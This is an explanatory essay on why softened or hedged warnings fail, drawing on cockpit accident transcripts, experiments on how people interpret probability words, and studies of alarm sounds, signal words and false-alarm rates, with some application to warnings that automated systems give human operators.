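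The study's measure of success is also generous, because it counts a reply that keeps the topic alive even if nobody acts on the warning. When the United 173 engineer warned that fifteen minutes would run them low on fuel, someone the transcript doesn't identify answered "Right", and a reply like that would count.

The remaining hypotheses concerned planning and explanation. Crews did more of both once they recognised a problem and less once they recognised an emergency, perhaps because they felt the time for discussion had passed. If so, a warning is more likely to lead to a considered plan if it arrives while the crew sees a problem but not yet an emergency. Captains produced 62% of the planning and explanation, though the difference between ranks was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086).

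### Why the pattern doesn't prove a cause

Every flight in the sample ended in an accident, and the researchers chose transcripts in which the crew's coordination had clearly broken down. The sample can't show how often soft warnings fail, because it excludes ordinary flights, where captains may have understood thousands of them at once.

The soft wording may also not have caused the failures. People tend to soften suggestions they consider unimportant or doubtful, and a captain may be right to give those less attention. An overbearing captain could produce the same pattern by making subordinates timid and also ignoring them, and then blunter suggestions might not have worked any better.

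The 1,725 speech acts came from only 25 speakers. If one distracted captain ignores ten soft remarks, a test that treats them as ten independent cases overstates the evidence. Goguen and colleagues checked that the most talkative speaker of each rank was no softer or blunter than others of that rank. This rules out one unusual speaker dominating the sample, but it doesn't show that remarks within a flight are independent.

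Simulators avoid some of these problems, because several crews can face a similar emergency and most of them will handle it safely. In *Group Interaction in the Cockpit*, Krifka, Martens and Schwarz compared the two best-rated and three worst-rated crews from a set of simulated flights, analyzing about 6,900 units of speech. Crews talked more when their workload was high, but how much they talked had no clear relation to how well they performed. With five crews, the researchers did not expect statistically significant results and aimed only to find patterns for later study.

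### Hints, commands and what pilots prefer to hear

Questionnaires give up realism for a fairer comparison. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave 69 captains and 88 first officers from three US airlines eight written incidents in which the other pilot, who was flying, had made a mistake. In one, the aircraft was heading for a storm 25 miles away. The participants wrote down exactly what they would say, and the researchers sorted the requests into six types:

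| Type | Example | Left to the hearer |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | Nothing |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | Which way to turn |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | Which way, and when |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | Which way, and when |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | Which way, and whether to turn at all |
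| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | What to do |

Captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted, but both were more direct when the risk was high. Commands rose from 47% of captains' requests in the low-risk incidents to 63% in the high-risk ones. Fischer reports in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* that the three most direct types of request together rose from 24% to 47% of first officers' requests, though hints were still their most common choice. In the high-risk incidents, first officers also seemed to hint more when the captain's mistake was embarrassing, as politeness theory predicts, but in the low-risk incidents they were more direct about embarrassing mistakes.

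These habits can vary between groups. Among 376 pilots from three European countries, captains and first officers differed less than they did in the US, and one group of first officers used mainly commands when the risk was high. A smaller comparison of men and women in the US found that rank, not gender, determined who gave commands and who hinted.

A separate group of 63 US pilots then imagined that they had just made the mistake and rated how effective the same types of request would be in getting them to correct it. Captains rated obligation statements, preferences and hints from first officers above commands from them. First officers also preferred captains to use obligation statements, and both groups rated these above commands even when the risk was high. Both groups gave higher ratings to requests that included a reason, and considered them just as direct as requests without one.

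The obligation statement in the table begins with "I think", which is usually a hedge, but it also names the action and conveys that the crew must take it soon. Such a hedge seems to do little harm when the rest of the sentence makes the action and its timing clear.

However, the ratings are weak evidence about emergencies. The researchers defined an effective remark as one that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate", so a rude command could score badly even if it got an immediate response. The raters had also just read a description of their mistake, so they already knew what a hint referred to, unlike the captains who most need a warning.

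### Is a hint the same as sugarcoating?

A newspaper writer concluded from this research that co-pilots are too timid with captains and all need assertiveness training. Fischer and Orasanu objected in a letter published in the Los Angeles Times, *Research Doesn't Back Conclusions*. By "hint" they meant a statement of a problem or goal that leaves the requested action implied, such as "You are 15 knots too slow." They wrote that such a hint has nothing in common with sugarcoating and is often enough to make the captain speed up, whereas an order might only cause annoyance. The US first officers in their study used hints 38% of the time. The study covered only first reactions, so it gave no reason to think first officers would keep hinting if the captain didn't respond.

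The objection is fair for a remark like that one, which is precise and has one obvious remedy. It applies less well to "That return at 25 miles looks mean", although it is in the same category. The fuel reports on United 173 fall in between. "About three on the fuel" is precise, but the captain, who was thinking about the landing gear, had to combine it with the rate of fuel use and the distance to the runway to see that it meant "land now".

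A recording from another crash contains warnings with real hedges. On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida jet took off from Washington with snow and ice on it and crashed into the Potomac River. During the takeoff run, the first officer noticed that the engine readings looked wrong. In an earlier report from the same project, *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication*, Fischer quotes his first comment, "That don't seem right, does it?" The captain said it was right. The first officer disagreed, but a few seconds later he conceded, "Ah, maybe it is."

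The first officer's doubt was probably sincere, because a frozen indicator was giving a false reading of engine power. But it was still a reason to stop, because braking early in a takeoff run usually causes little more than a delay, and continuing with too little power can be fatal. The captain addressed only whether the reading was correct, and the first officer never said what they should do if they couldn't tell.

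### How a warning weakened on its way to the controllers

Fear of a superior doesn't explain every softened warning. On 25 January 1990, Avianca Flight 52 was nearing New York from Colombia with 158 people on board. Controllers had put it in a holding pattern three times because of bad weather, for a total of 77 minutes. According to the NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), the first officer, who was handling the radio, told a controller at 20:44, "I think we need priority." When the controller asked how long the flight could hold and where else it could land, the first officer said it could hold for about five minutes and no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston.

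A second controller, who was arranging the approach by telephone, missed part of that exchange. He told the next control unit that the flight could hold for only five more minutes, but not that it could no longer reach its alternate airport. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that controllers then assigned the plane a normal approach behind other waiting aircraft. The first officer told his colleagues in the cockpit, "They are giving us priority."

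The first attempt to land failed. At 21:24 the captain ordered, "Tell them we are in emergency." The first officer read back the heading the tower had just given him and added that they would try again and "we're running out of fuel". The tower replied "Okay". The captain repeated the order and asked whether he had told them, and the first officer said he had. About two minutes later, another controller proposed taking the plane about 15 miles north-east before turning it back, and asked whether that was fine with its fuel. "I guess so thank you very much," the first officer answered. The engines began to fail six minutes after that, and 73 people died in the crash.

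The captain had chosen the right word, "emergency", but the first officer instead told the controllers that the plane was "running out of fuel". He said this at the end of a routine acknowledgement, and left out how many minutes of fuel remained and what the crew needed from the controllers. When the controller asked about the fuel, the first officer had a last chance to correct the misunderstanding, but he answered "I guess so".

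The first officer's reasons for not saying "emergency" are uncertain. The crew did not speak English among themselves, and the NTSB raised foreign crews' English as a safety issue. It also listed the lack of standard, understandable terms for minimum and emergency fuel as a contributing factor. Without agreed terms, a crew could believe that asking for "priority" was enough, while a controller heard one more request to fit in among the others. The captain also could not tell from "I already advised him" that the first officer had left out the word "emergency".

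### Graded assertiveness

Graded assertiveness is a technique for the situation that Fischer and Orasanu left unstudied, when the first hint fails. It teaches a junior crew member to start mildly and become more forceful each time the senior one doesn't respond. On United 173, the engineer might have gone through four steps (the wording here is invented):

1. "How long do you expect to hold, with 3,000 pounds left?"
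2. "I'm worried that we'll run out of fuel before we land."
3. "We need to turn for the airport now."
4. "Captain, turn now. I'm declaring an emergency."

The first step has little downside if the captain already has a plan. The later steps keep politeness from delaying a clear warning indefinitely. But this training could also weaken the early steps, because a captain who expects real concerns to reach step 3 may wait until then to respond.

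Goguen and colleagues noted that several NTSB reports had recommended assertiveness training. They thought crews would accept it easily, since people already speak more directly in emergencies, but they only proposed to test it. Accident transcripts can't show whether the training works. Testing that would require comparing trained and untrained crews in the same simulated emergencies, ideally measuring how soon the captain acts as well as how firmly the junior officer speaks.

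Airlines changed their training anyway. Flying's *A Watershed Event* credits United 173 with the spread of crew resource management, a broader programme of training in communication and decision-making. Krifka and colleagues judged that the training had definitely made commercial aviation safer, as far as anyone can estimate this. But their judgement covers the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much graded assertiveness contributed.

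### From crews to machines

The listener's part in these failures carries over most easily to warnings from machines. Fischer describes two ways indirect speech can fail: listeners may take the words at face value and miss the request, or they may mistake politeness for indecision. Both errors can happen with text on a screen. An operator absorbed in another fault could read "pressure slightly high" much as the United captain heard "about three on the fuel". How often this happens may differ with machines, because a captain also knows the colleague's voice and habits, while an operator knows the system's record of false alarms.

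Most of a crew member's reasons for softening a warning don't apply to a monitoring program, which can display "Shut down pump 2" without risking a career or offending a captain. A designer can also change the wording of every message at once, while an airline has to train each first officer. The low ratings for commands may not apply to machines either, because colleagues object to commands partly for disrupting the crew. The preference for a request with a reason is more likely to hold, since a reason also lets the overseer check whether the action makes sense.

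People usually speak more directly as they recognise more danger, and they do so without much thought, but a program has to be designed to do it. If a program has only one message, an overseer who expects it to warn as a person would may wrongly take unchanged wording as a sign that nothing has got worse. People can also easily notice when a reply doesn't fit their warning, which a program has to be designed to do as well. The United engineer could hear that the captain had gone on to talk about the landing gear, and could have tried again. If a program receives only a click on "Acknowledge", it has no way to detect whether the operator has understood, just as the Avianca first officer couldn't tell from the tower's "Okay" whether the controller had understood.

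## Experiments on words of probability

Laboratory experiments can measure the probability people infer from a softened warning, which a cockpit recording cannot show. Researchers can keep a phrase the same, change one feature of the situation and ask many people what they understood. Psychologists call words such as "possibly", "likely" and "a small chance" verbal probabilities. Most of the experiments use medical news, forecasts or climate reports.

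### Putting a number on "possibly"

The simplest method is to ask people which number they think the speaker had in mind. Many researchers also ask for the lowest and highest numbers the speaker could have meant, because a single number doesn't show how vague the phrase is. In a more detailed method, participants rate how well each of several probabilities, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, fits the phrase, usually on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). These ratings form a *membership function*, and its peak is the probability with the highest rating.

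How people interpret a word of probability depends on the event as well as the word. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, tested professional weather forecasters on medical situations and students on weather-style forecasts. Participants took both the neutral word "possible" and stronger words such as "usually" to mean higher probabilities when the event was more common. An operator who has often seen a pump fail will therefore probably take "a failure is possible" to mean a higher probability than a newcomer will.

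"Likely" can also describe an outcome with a low probability. In the lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) describes a study in which people saw the probabilities of different costs for a highway. A cost in the middle band had a probability of only 16%, but 79% of participants called it likely. Few called the costs at either end likely, even where the probability was the same. People seem to use "likely" for whatever is typical. A message that a tank will "likely" be empty in an hour may therefore mean that an hour is the most typical time, not that the probability is above one half.

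### The climate panel's phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors a fixed list of phrases with numerical meanings. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the phrases as the panel intends. They recruited 223 people from a university community to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants moved a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the panel's authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

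One group saw only the sentences. A second could click a button at any time to see the panel's list of meanings. A third saw the panel's numerical range printed beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it. The table combines the first two groups in one column and the last two in another.

| Phrase | Panel's meaning | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers in the text |
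|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, readers interpreted the extreme phrases as closer to 50%, and their median estimate for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely". Individual interpretations also varied widely, and a quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. A system's report that a failure is "very likely" can therefore sound fairly unsure to some readers.

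The list behind the button helped only a little. For the four phrases in the table, 13.5% of the ranges given by people who had the list lay entirely within the panel's ranges, compared with 6.1% for people without it. Putting numbers in the sentence itself worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the panel's range from 53% to 41%. That is still a high error rate for people who had a suitable range in front of them, and half of them put at least some phrases in the wrong order.

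Some of the confusion may be due to the test sentences. To balance the set, the researchers reversed the wording of four sentences, which produced statements such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who loses track of the two negatives will give far too high a number. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same phrase, so this is probably only part of the explanation. The pull towards the middle also occurs outside the United States. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found it in a study of 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

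Budescu (2016) advised the panel to let its authors print a narrower range, such as "Likely (65%–75%)", where the data justify one. The 2009 paper also recommends defining the event precisely before attaching a probability to it, because readers may disagree about what counts as large in "a large abrupt transition". Readers of the pump message may likewise disagree about what counts as "slightly outside its usual range".

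### The same phrase for a worse outcome

In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton (1990) examined whether people read a phrase differently when the outcome is worse. Patt and Schrag (2003) describe one of Weber and Hilton's experiments in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*. Participants considered a doctor who used the same phrase, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. For each condition, they gave the probability they thought the doctor had in mind.

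Conditions that differ in severity are hard to compare because they also differ in how common they are. Weber and Hilton concluded that severity had an effect in addition to the base rate, and that some strong effects of context were due to neither. People read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was worse. Weber and Hilton suggested that a severe outcome draws attention to the higher probabilities the phrase could cover, which they called a "worry effect".

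This severity effect could keep overseers from underreacting to hedged warnings about grave dangers, since they would partly correct for the hedge without being told to. But it can also make them overreact, because the rule *p* × *H* > *C* already includes the harm, and someone who also raises *p* because *H* is large counts the harm twice.

### Tact or doubt?

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, attributed the severity effect to politeness. A patient who hears "you will possibly become deaf" may suspect that the doctor is fairly sure and is trying to break the news gently. In *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (2005), the same researchers found that people took "possibly" and "probably" to mean higher probabilities in criticisms and impositions than in remarks that did not threaten anyone's face.

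To test the explanation, they asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same for deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so the base rate couldn't explain a difference. For each condition, participants rated how well every probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten, matched what the doctor thought. Participants then said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or because he wanted to be tactful. The final sample excluded 131 people who considered insomnia worse news than deafness.

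| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who took "possibly" as tact | 17% | 60% |
| Average peak among those who took it as doubt | 57% | 55% |
| Average peak among those who took it as tact | 71% | 74% |
| Average peak among all participants | 59% | 67% |

Severity made little difference to the probability that people within each group took the word to mean, but it greatly changed how many people thought the doctor was being tactful. If 60% had taken the word as tact for insomnia, as they did for deafness, and the two groups' numbers had stayed the same, the overall average for insomnia would have risen from 59% to about 65%, most of the way to the figure for deafness. Among the 295 participants who thought the doctor was unsure both times, the severity effect disappeared, with peaks of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

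The experiment doesn't prove that participants suspected tact before they judged deafness probable. They gave their probabilities before they explained the doctor's motive, so some who already thought deafness was probable may have inferred afterwards that he was being tactful. A firmer test would assign the motive at random, for instance by telling half the participants that this doctor never softens bad news.

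The effect is also small compared with the differences between people. Severity moved the average peak by eight percentage points, while the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers lay from the average, was more than thirty. So a designer who knew only that a danger was severe could not predict how a particular overseer would read "possibly".

### Other explanations of the severity effect

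The psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner favour an explanation based on the consequences of error. Underestimating the chance of a disaster can have much worse results than overestimating it, so it makes sense to err upwards when a phrase is vague. This explanation does not require anyone to be tactful, so the effect should also appear in impersonal statements, such as those about an environmental hazard.

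Some studies of numerical probabilities also suggest that tact can't be the whole explanation. *The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities* (1997) reports that people rated numerical probabilities as larger when they concerned hazards that could cause a catastrophe. A second study found similar results after controlling for the base rate. Windschitl and Weber (1999) found that context changed people's sense of certainty even after an expert had given a precise forecast such as "70%". Their results suggest that people judge likelihood partly by how well an event fits the situation, separately from how common they believe it to be.

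A patient might still suspect a doctor of choosing a number out of kindness, but it is more plausible that the doctor would say "possibly" for that reason. However, these two studies measured how large or certain a given number *seemed*, which worry could affect. Which number a word stands for is a separate question, and tact could affect the answer.

It is also unclear whether listeners are right to correct for tact. According to *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, almost all earlier research had focused on hearers. If doctors soften grave news less than patients assume, patients who correct for it will be too alarmed. However, Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite an analysis of American speech in which 39% of probability words served to protect someone's face, so listeners often have reason to suspect tact.

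### When "some" could mean everyone

Tact can also weaken a scalar implicature, such as the inference from "some" to "not all". Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, asked each of 53 French students to imagine that five club members had discussed the student's poem or recipe in the student's absence. One member then reported that "some people" had loved it, or that "some people" had hated it. When told that some people had loved it, 83% of participants ruled out the possibility that everyone had, compared with only 58% when told that some people had hated it.

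So politeness made the reassuring inference less common, but a majority still drew it. If people read warnings the same way, a speaker who softens "all of the sensors have failed" to "some of the sensors have failed" will mislead most of the audience into thinking that others still work.

Bad news might have this effect even when the speaker isn't being tactful, because someone who learns that a few guests hated a dish may already know enough not to cook it again. To check this, the researchers gave 120 British students stories about a trip or a chilli. In the stories, some participants had organised the trip or cooked the chilli, while others were only deciding whether to recommend someone else's. They rated from 1 to 10 how likely the speaker was to say "some people" if she knew that all six people had loved it or hated it.

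When the participant was responsible, the average rating rose from 4.1 for "loved" to 5.6 for "hated". When a stranger was responsible, it rose only from 3.9 to 4.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The contrast between the two groups was barely significant (*p* = 0.05), but it fits the idea that people suspect a speaker of being tactful mainly when the news reflects on them.

A third experiment, with 50 students, confirmed that listeners recognise the trade-off. The students considered a speaker inaccurate and rather dishonest, but also kind, if she said that "some people" hated a speech when she knew that everyone had.

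### Polite words in an emergency

These results might seem to contradict the cockpit recordings, in which captains missed softened warnings about real danger. Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys (2011) reviewed the evidence in *The risk of polite misunderstandings* and concluded that politeness takes effort to interpret and leaves listeners less sure what a speaker means. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings*, they argued that people are most likely to be polite about sensitive matters, including some where confusion can be disastrous, such as an in-flight emergency or choosing a medical treatment.

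The laboratory participants also had an easier task than the captains. "You will possibly suffer from deafness" states the bad outcome, and the participants had time to consider why the doctor had said "possibly". Live Science's *Kind Words Can Lead to Harsh Consequences* describes a first officer who tried to warn his captain about a dangerous amount of ice by telling him to look how it was hanging on. The captain had to work out that the ice was dangerous before he could wonder whether the first officer was understating the danger.

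Bonnefon and colleagues left open whether a heavy workload would strengthen or weaken the effect of face-threatening news. They cite experiments in which people were less likely to take "some" to mean "not all" when they had to answer quickly or do a second task at the same time. A busy overseer might therefore be less likely to infer from a hedge that there is no emergency. But the same pressure could also keep them from suspecting that the speaker is being tactful.

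Besides assertiveness training, whose effect was still unclear, the reviewers suggested studying whether a particular tone of voice marks a polite understatement and, if so, teaching pilots to treat that tone as a warning. Text on a screen has no tone of voice, but a designer can remove the polite wording.

### Words that point towards or away from action

Two phrases can express about the same probability and still lead people to opposite decisions. "There is a small chance that the seal will fail" draws attention to the failure, while "it is doubtful that the seal will fail" draws attention to the seal holding. Teigen calls this property *directionality*. Teigen and Brun (2003) class phrases such as "probable" and "possible" as positive and ones such as "not certain" and "doubtful" as negative. "Positive" here means only that the phrase draws attention to the event happening, which in a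 warning is the bad outcome.

Teigen and Brun devised a test for the direction of a phrase in which people finish a sentence with a reason. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because...", people give reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because...", they give reasons against one, such as new oil fields. People disagree about the probability that a phrase expresses, but according to Teigen they agree about its direction.

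The direction of a phrase can even outweigh the probability it conveys when people judge a forecast. Teigen invented two forecasters, one who thought it "possible" that oil would reach $20 and one who thought it "not quite certain". About two thirds of participants said that the second had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, and about two thirds of them said that the first had been more right. An overseer reviewing a system's past warnings could make the same mistake, and give more credit to a vague "possible" than to a "not quite certain" that was closer to the truth.

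Directionality also affects decisions. Teigen describes experiments with Brun in which people would try a treatment with "some possibility" of helping but not one whose benefit was "somewhat uncertain". They treated the choice of words as a recommendation. That is often reasonable with a human adviser, since someone who stresses the chance of success probably favours the treatment. It is less reasonable with a program that prints "unlikely" for every probability below a third, because the direction was set by the programmer's list, perhaps without anyone considering that readers would take it as a recommendation.

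When a danger is improbable but still worth acting on, "a small chance of a burst" is therefore a better warning than "a burst is unlikely". It conveys an equally low probability but directs the operator's attention to the burst they have to prevent, whereas "unlikely" directs it away.

Emphasizing certainty can make a statement less believable. Teigen reports that people found "Jack has two cars" more believable than "It is certain that Jack has two cars". He suggests that mentioning certainty implies that someone has doubted the claim, or makes a fact sound like a judgement. When there is no doubt that a valve is shut, a system should therefore display "Valve shut", without adding that this is certain.

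### Rewording statements about hazards

The IPCC's list uses "unlikely" and similar negative phrases for all low probabilities. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared these with positive phrases such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought there was less scientific agreement behind an outcome when the phrase was negative. A reader could thus take "unlikely" as a sign that the experts disagree, when they may all agree that the probability is low but real. Teigen advises describing such risks as low probabilities, because people tend to disregard an outcome described as unlikely.

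Role-playing research on the same list tested decisions rather than beliefs about scientific agreement. Participants received forecasts with either the panel's negative phrases or positive phrases that conveyed similar probabilities, then decided whether to take precautions. Those given the positive phrases less often failed to take a necessary precaution. They also trusted their phrases more, although people rated the negative ones more useful for deciding. This task is closer to an overseer's than estimating a number is, but the participants weren't protecting anything real. Wording that makes people more cautious can also lead to more unnecessary precautions, so whether it is an improvement depends on how burdensome those are.

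### If the sender is a machine

A hedged warning may seem less urgent when people know a program wrote it than when a colleague uses the same words. If people raise their estimates for hedged bad news because they think the speaker is being tactful, they may see no reason for a program to be tactful and take its hedge as plain doubt. This is an inference, since the speakers in the experiments on tact were human.

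Judging roughly from the figures for deafness, the average peak might have been about 55% instead of 67% if everyone had taken "possibly" as doubt. Whether this difference matters depends on the cost of acting. Both figures are far above the threshold for the $500 pump inspection. But if the only way to prevent the $200,000 loss is a shutdown that costs $120,000, the threshold is 60%, and an operator who trusted the lower figure would keep the pump running. Few operators would do this calculation during a fault, and some might skip even the $500 inspection because the system seemed unsure.

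The loss might also be smaller, for two reasons. The chilli experiment suggests that people suspect tact mainly when the news reflects on them, and a worn seal embarrasses an operator only if they should have replaced it. Operators might therefore correct little for a hedge about the seal, even from a human colleague. Some overseers may attribute tact to the people who wrote the program's messages, or to a language model that has learned from polite text.

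A direct test would show overseers the same hedged warnings, each randomly attributed to a colleague or a program. The warnings would cover mild and grave faults with the same base rate, and some would imply that the overseer had made a mistake. If the tact explanation is right, severity should raise the estimates less when the sender is a program, especially for faults that reflect on the overseer. If people are guarding against a harmful error, severity should raise the estimates about equally for both senders. Participants should also decide whether to shut something down, under time pressure and with money at stake for both missed failures and needless shutdowns, because the number they choose on a slider may not predict what they do.

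## Experiments on alarm sounds, signal words and graded alarms

Many automated warnings contain no sentences, so an overseer may have to judge how soon to act from only a tone, a colour or a single word such as "caution". *Perceived urgency* is how urgent people judge a signal to be, and researchers usually measure it with ratings or response times. *Urgency mapping* means matching perceived urgency to the urgency of the situation, so that the most alarming sound goes with the gravest danger. If the mapping is wrong, a serious fault can trigger only a gentle chime, which understates the danger as much as mild wording does.

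### How a sound conveys urgency

Designers usually build an alarm from short pulses of sound, repeated in a pattern. In *Improving auditory warning design*, Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991) changed one property of such sounds at a time and measured how urgent each version seemed to listeners. Their first series of experiments varied the pulse itself, including its pitch, and the second varied the pattern's speed, rhythm, pitch range and melody. The properties in both series had clear and consistent effects, and higher and faster sounds seemed more urgent.

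The last experiment tested whether these results could predict the urgency of new alarms. Edworthy and colleagues designed 13 warnings and predicted their order of urgency. The order they obtained from listeners correlated strongly with the prediction. A designer can therefore rank a set of sounds by urgency before testing them on listeners. But a correct ranking doesn't show how much the sounds differ in urgency, and two neighbouring alarms might sound almost equally urgent.

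Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993) measured the steps in a second paper with the same main title. Psychologists often describe the relation between a physical property and how strong it seems with a power function:

*U* = *k* × *S*^*m*

Here *U* is perceived urgency, *S* is a physical property such as the number of pulses per second, and *k* and *m* are constants that researchers estimate from listeners' judgements. If *m* is 1, doubling the pulse rate doubles the perceived urgency. If *m* is 0.5, the designer has to quadruple the pulse rate to double the urgency. The same range of a property with a higher *m* therefore lets a designer create a larger difference in urgency between minor and grave alarms.

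In principle, the functions let a designer replace a change in one property with an equivalent change in another, such as a rise in pitch with a rise in speed. Hellier and colleagues predicted the order of urgency well this way, but some properties still added more urgency than others after the researchers had equalised them. They suggested that an equal step might use up more of one property's available range than another's.

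Real alarms often don't follow these relations. Haas and Edworthy (1995), in *Modeling the perceived urgency of multitone signals*, describe a serious mismatch in some workplaces between how urgent a warning sounds and how urgent the situation is. Their experiment combined three pitches (200, 500 and 800 hertz) with three gaps between signals (0, 300 and 500 milliseconds), because a designer has to choose several properties at once.

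### "Deadly", "danger" and "note"

The order of signal words by perceived hazard is also fairly stable at the extremes. Amer and Maris describe a 1990 study by Wogalter and Silver in which people rated 84 possible signal words without context. "Deadly" conveyed the most hazard and "note" the least. Later work found that different groups largely agreed on such ratings, and that the rating method made little difference. The order is less reliable in the middle of the scale, as with "warning" and "caution".

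Amer and Maris extended this work to computer messages. They asked 316 business students to rate 29 combinations of signal words and icons, on a ten-point scale, for the severity of the problem they implied. Adding an icon to a word raised the ratings. The students rated only severity, so the results don't show how soon they would have acted, even on a message they rated as severe.

Repetition weakens a message even if it is always true. In a second experiment, Amer and Maris found that people paid less attention to a message once they were used to it, an effect called habituation. A stronger word and icon reduced the effect. This works only if designers do it sparingly, because strengthening every familiar message will soon make the strong words familiar too.

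A spoken warning also has a tone of voice, which may be more or less urgent than the word. Hellier, Edworthy and colleagues (2002) found in *The Perceived Urgency of Speech Warnings* that people judge some words more urgent than others, and judge the same word more urgent when the speaker says it urgently. A synthetic voice that reads every message in the same calm tone therefore lacks a cue that a colleague's voice would give.

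The same spoken word can have different effects depending on what it refers to. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (Arabian, Goodridge and Merat, 2025) tested 48 drivers who were supervising a partly automated car in a simulator. The screens went grey for at least four seconds, and the drivers heard one word through headphones just before the picture returned or as it did. They then had to steer around a hazard. "Left" or "right" referred to the free lane in one drive and to the hazard's side in the other. Some trials in each drive used the word "look" instead.

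Drivers began to steer sooner and more accurately after a directional word than after "look", although the voice and loudness were the same. They controlled the car better and had a lower workload when the word named the free lane than when it named the hazard's side. Naming the hazard's side is indirect because the driver has to infer that the safe direction is the opposite one. Each drive used only one of the two meanings, so the experiment probably understates how confusing the indirect version could be in a car where drivers seldom hear it.

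### When a stronger signal works worse

Pairing the strongest word with the loudest sound may not be the best way to warn of a grave danger, though these ratings might suggest it is. *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase of reaction times* (Einhäuser, Neubert and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated driving study in which warnings worked best when "notice" came at 85 decibels or "danger" at 70. "Danger" at 85 decibels did about as badly as "notice" at 70.

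A mild word may thus do little harm if it is spoken loudly, but a mild word in a quiet voice is weak in both wording and volume. The same study suggests that raising the volume may make a warning less effective when the word is already strong. The study tested only two words at two sound levels, so it doesn't give a general formula for combining them.

To find the cause, Einhäuser and colleagues separated looking at an alert from responding to it. In their first experiment, 20 participants repeatedly pressed a button to show which side of a small square was open. In one trial out of eight, a second square with a frame around it appeared at the edge of their vision, along with a tone. They had to respond to this square before going on. The frame had eight levels of contrast and the tone eight levels of loudness, from 54 to 89 decibels.

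Participants looked at the second square sooner when the frame was brighter or the tone was louder. A louder tone also sped up the overall response, but a brighter frame did not do so significantly, because participants took longer to respond once they were looking at the square. The frame seemed to distract them from the task after helping them find it. In a second experiment, responses were fastest when the frame disappeared after 200 milliseconds and somewhat slower when it stayed longer.

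The differences were small, the task involved no danger, and one of the two statistical analyses of the first experiment did not detect the slowing after the first look. But the mechanism could easily apply to a flashing banner beside the text of a warning. The operator would notice the banner at once, but would then have to read a hedged sentence while the banner kept flashing.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

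A good detector can still give mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a system checks a machine 10,000 times, and a fault is present in 1% of the checks. If the system detects 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of the fault-free checks, it will give 95 true alarms and 495 false ones.

- The 100 checks with a fault produce 95 hits.
- The 9,900 checks without a fault produce 495 false alarms.
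- The share of alarms that are real is 95 ÷ (95 + 495), or about 16%.

Researchers call this share the *positive predictive value*. To raise it to 50%, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% without losing any hits. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) notes that well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that predict conflicts between aircraft.

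An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. The $500 pump inspection pays for itself if the alarm has more than a 0.25% chance of being real, so an operator should answer every alarm with a 16% chance. People tend to answer far fewer because of the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alarms make them slower or less likely to respond. In experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), participants' response rates tended to follow the reliability of the alarm. An operator who answered a random 16% of the alarms above would miss about 80 of the 95 detected faults.

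Matching the response rate to the alarm's reliability is a poor strategy even when missing a fault is no worse than making a wasted trip. If 70% of alarms are real, someone who answers all of them is right 70% of the time, while someone who answers a random 70% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Not everyone follows this matching strategy. In an experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), the share of participants who answered nearly every alarm rose from 8% when half the alarms were real to 90% when nine out of ten were. Many more participants ignored nearly all alarms once fewer than 40% were real.

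A single false warning can also have a large effect if it comes first. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) tested 80 drivers in a simulator. Each driver received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching, with a request to make way. One alert was false, and no vehicle came. This was the first alert for some drivers and the second for the others. The researchers measured how many seconds each driver held up the emergency vehicle.

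| | False alert first | True alert first |
|---|---|---|
| Delay at the first real vehicle | 8.45 s | 1.58 s |
| Delay at the second real vehicle | 3.95 s | 3.6 s |

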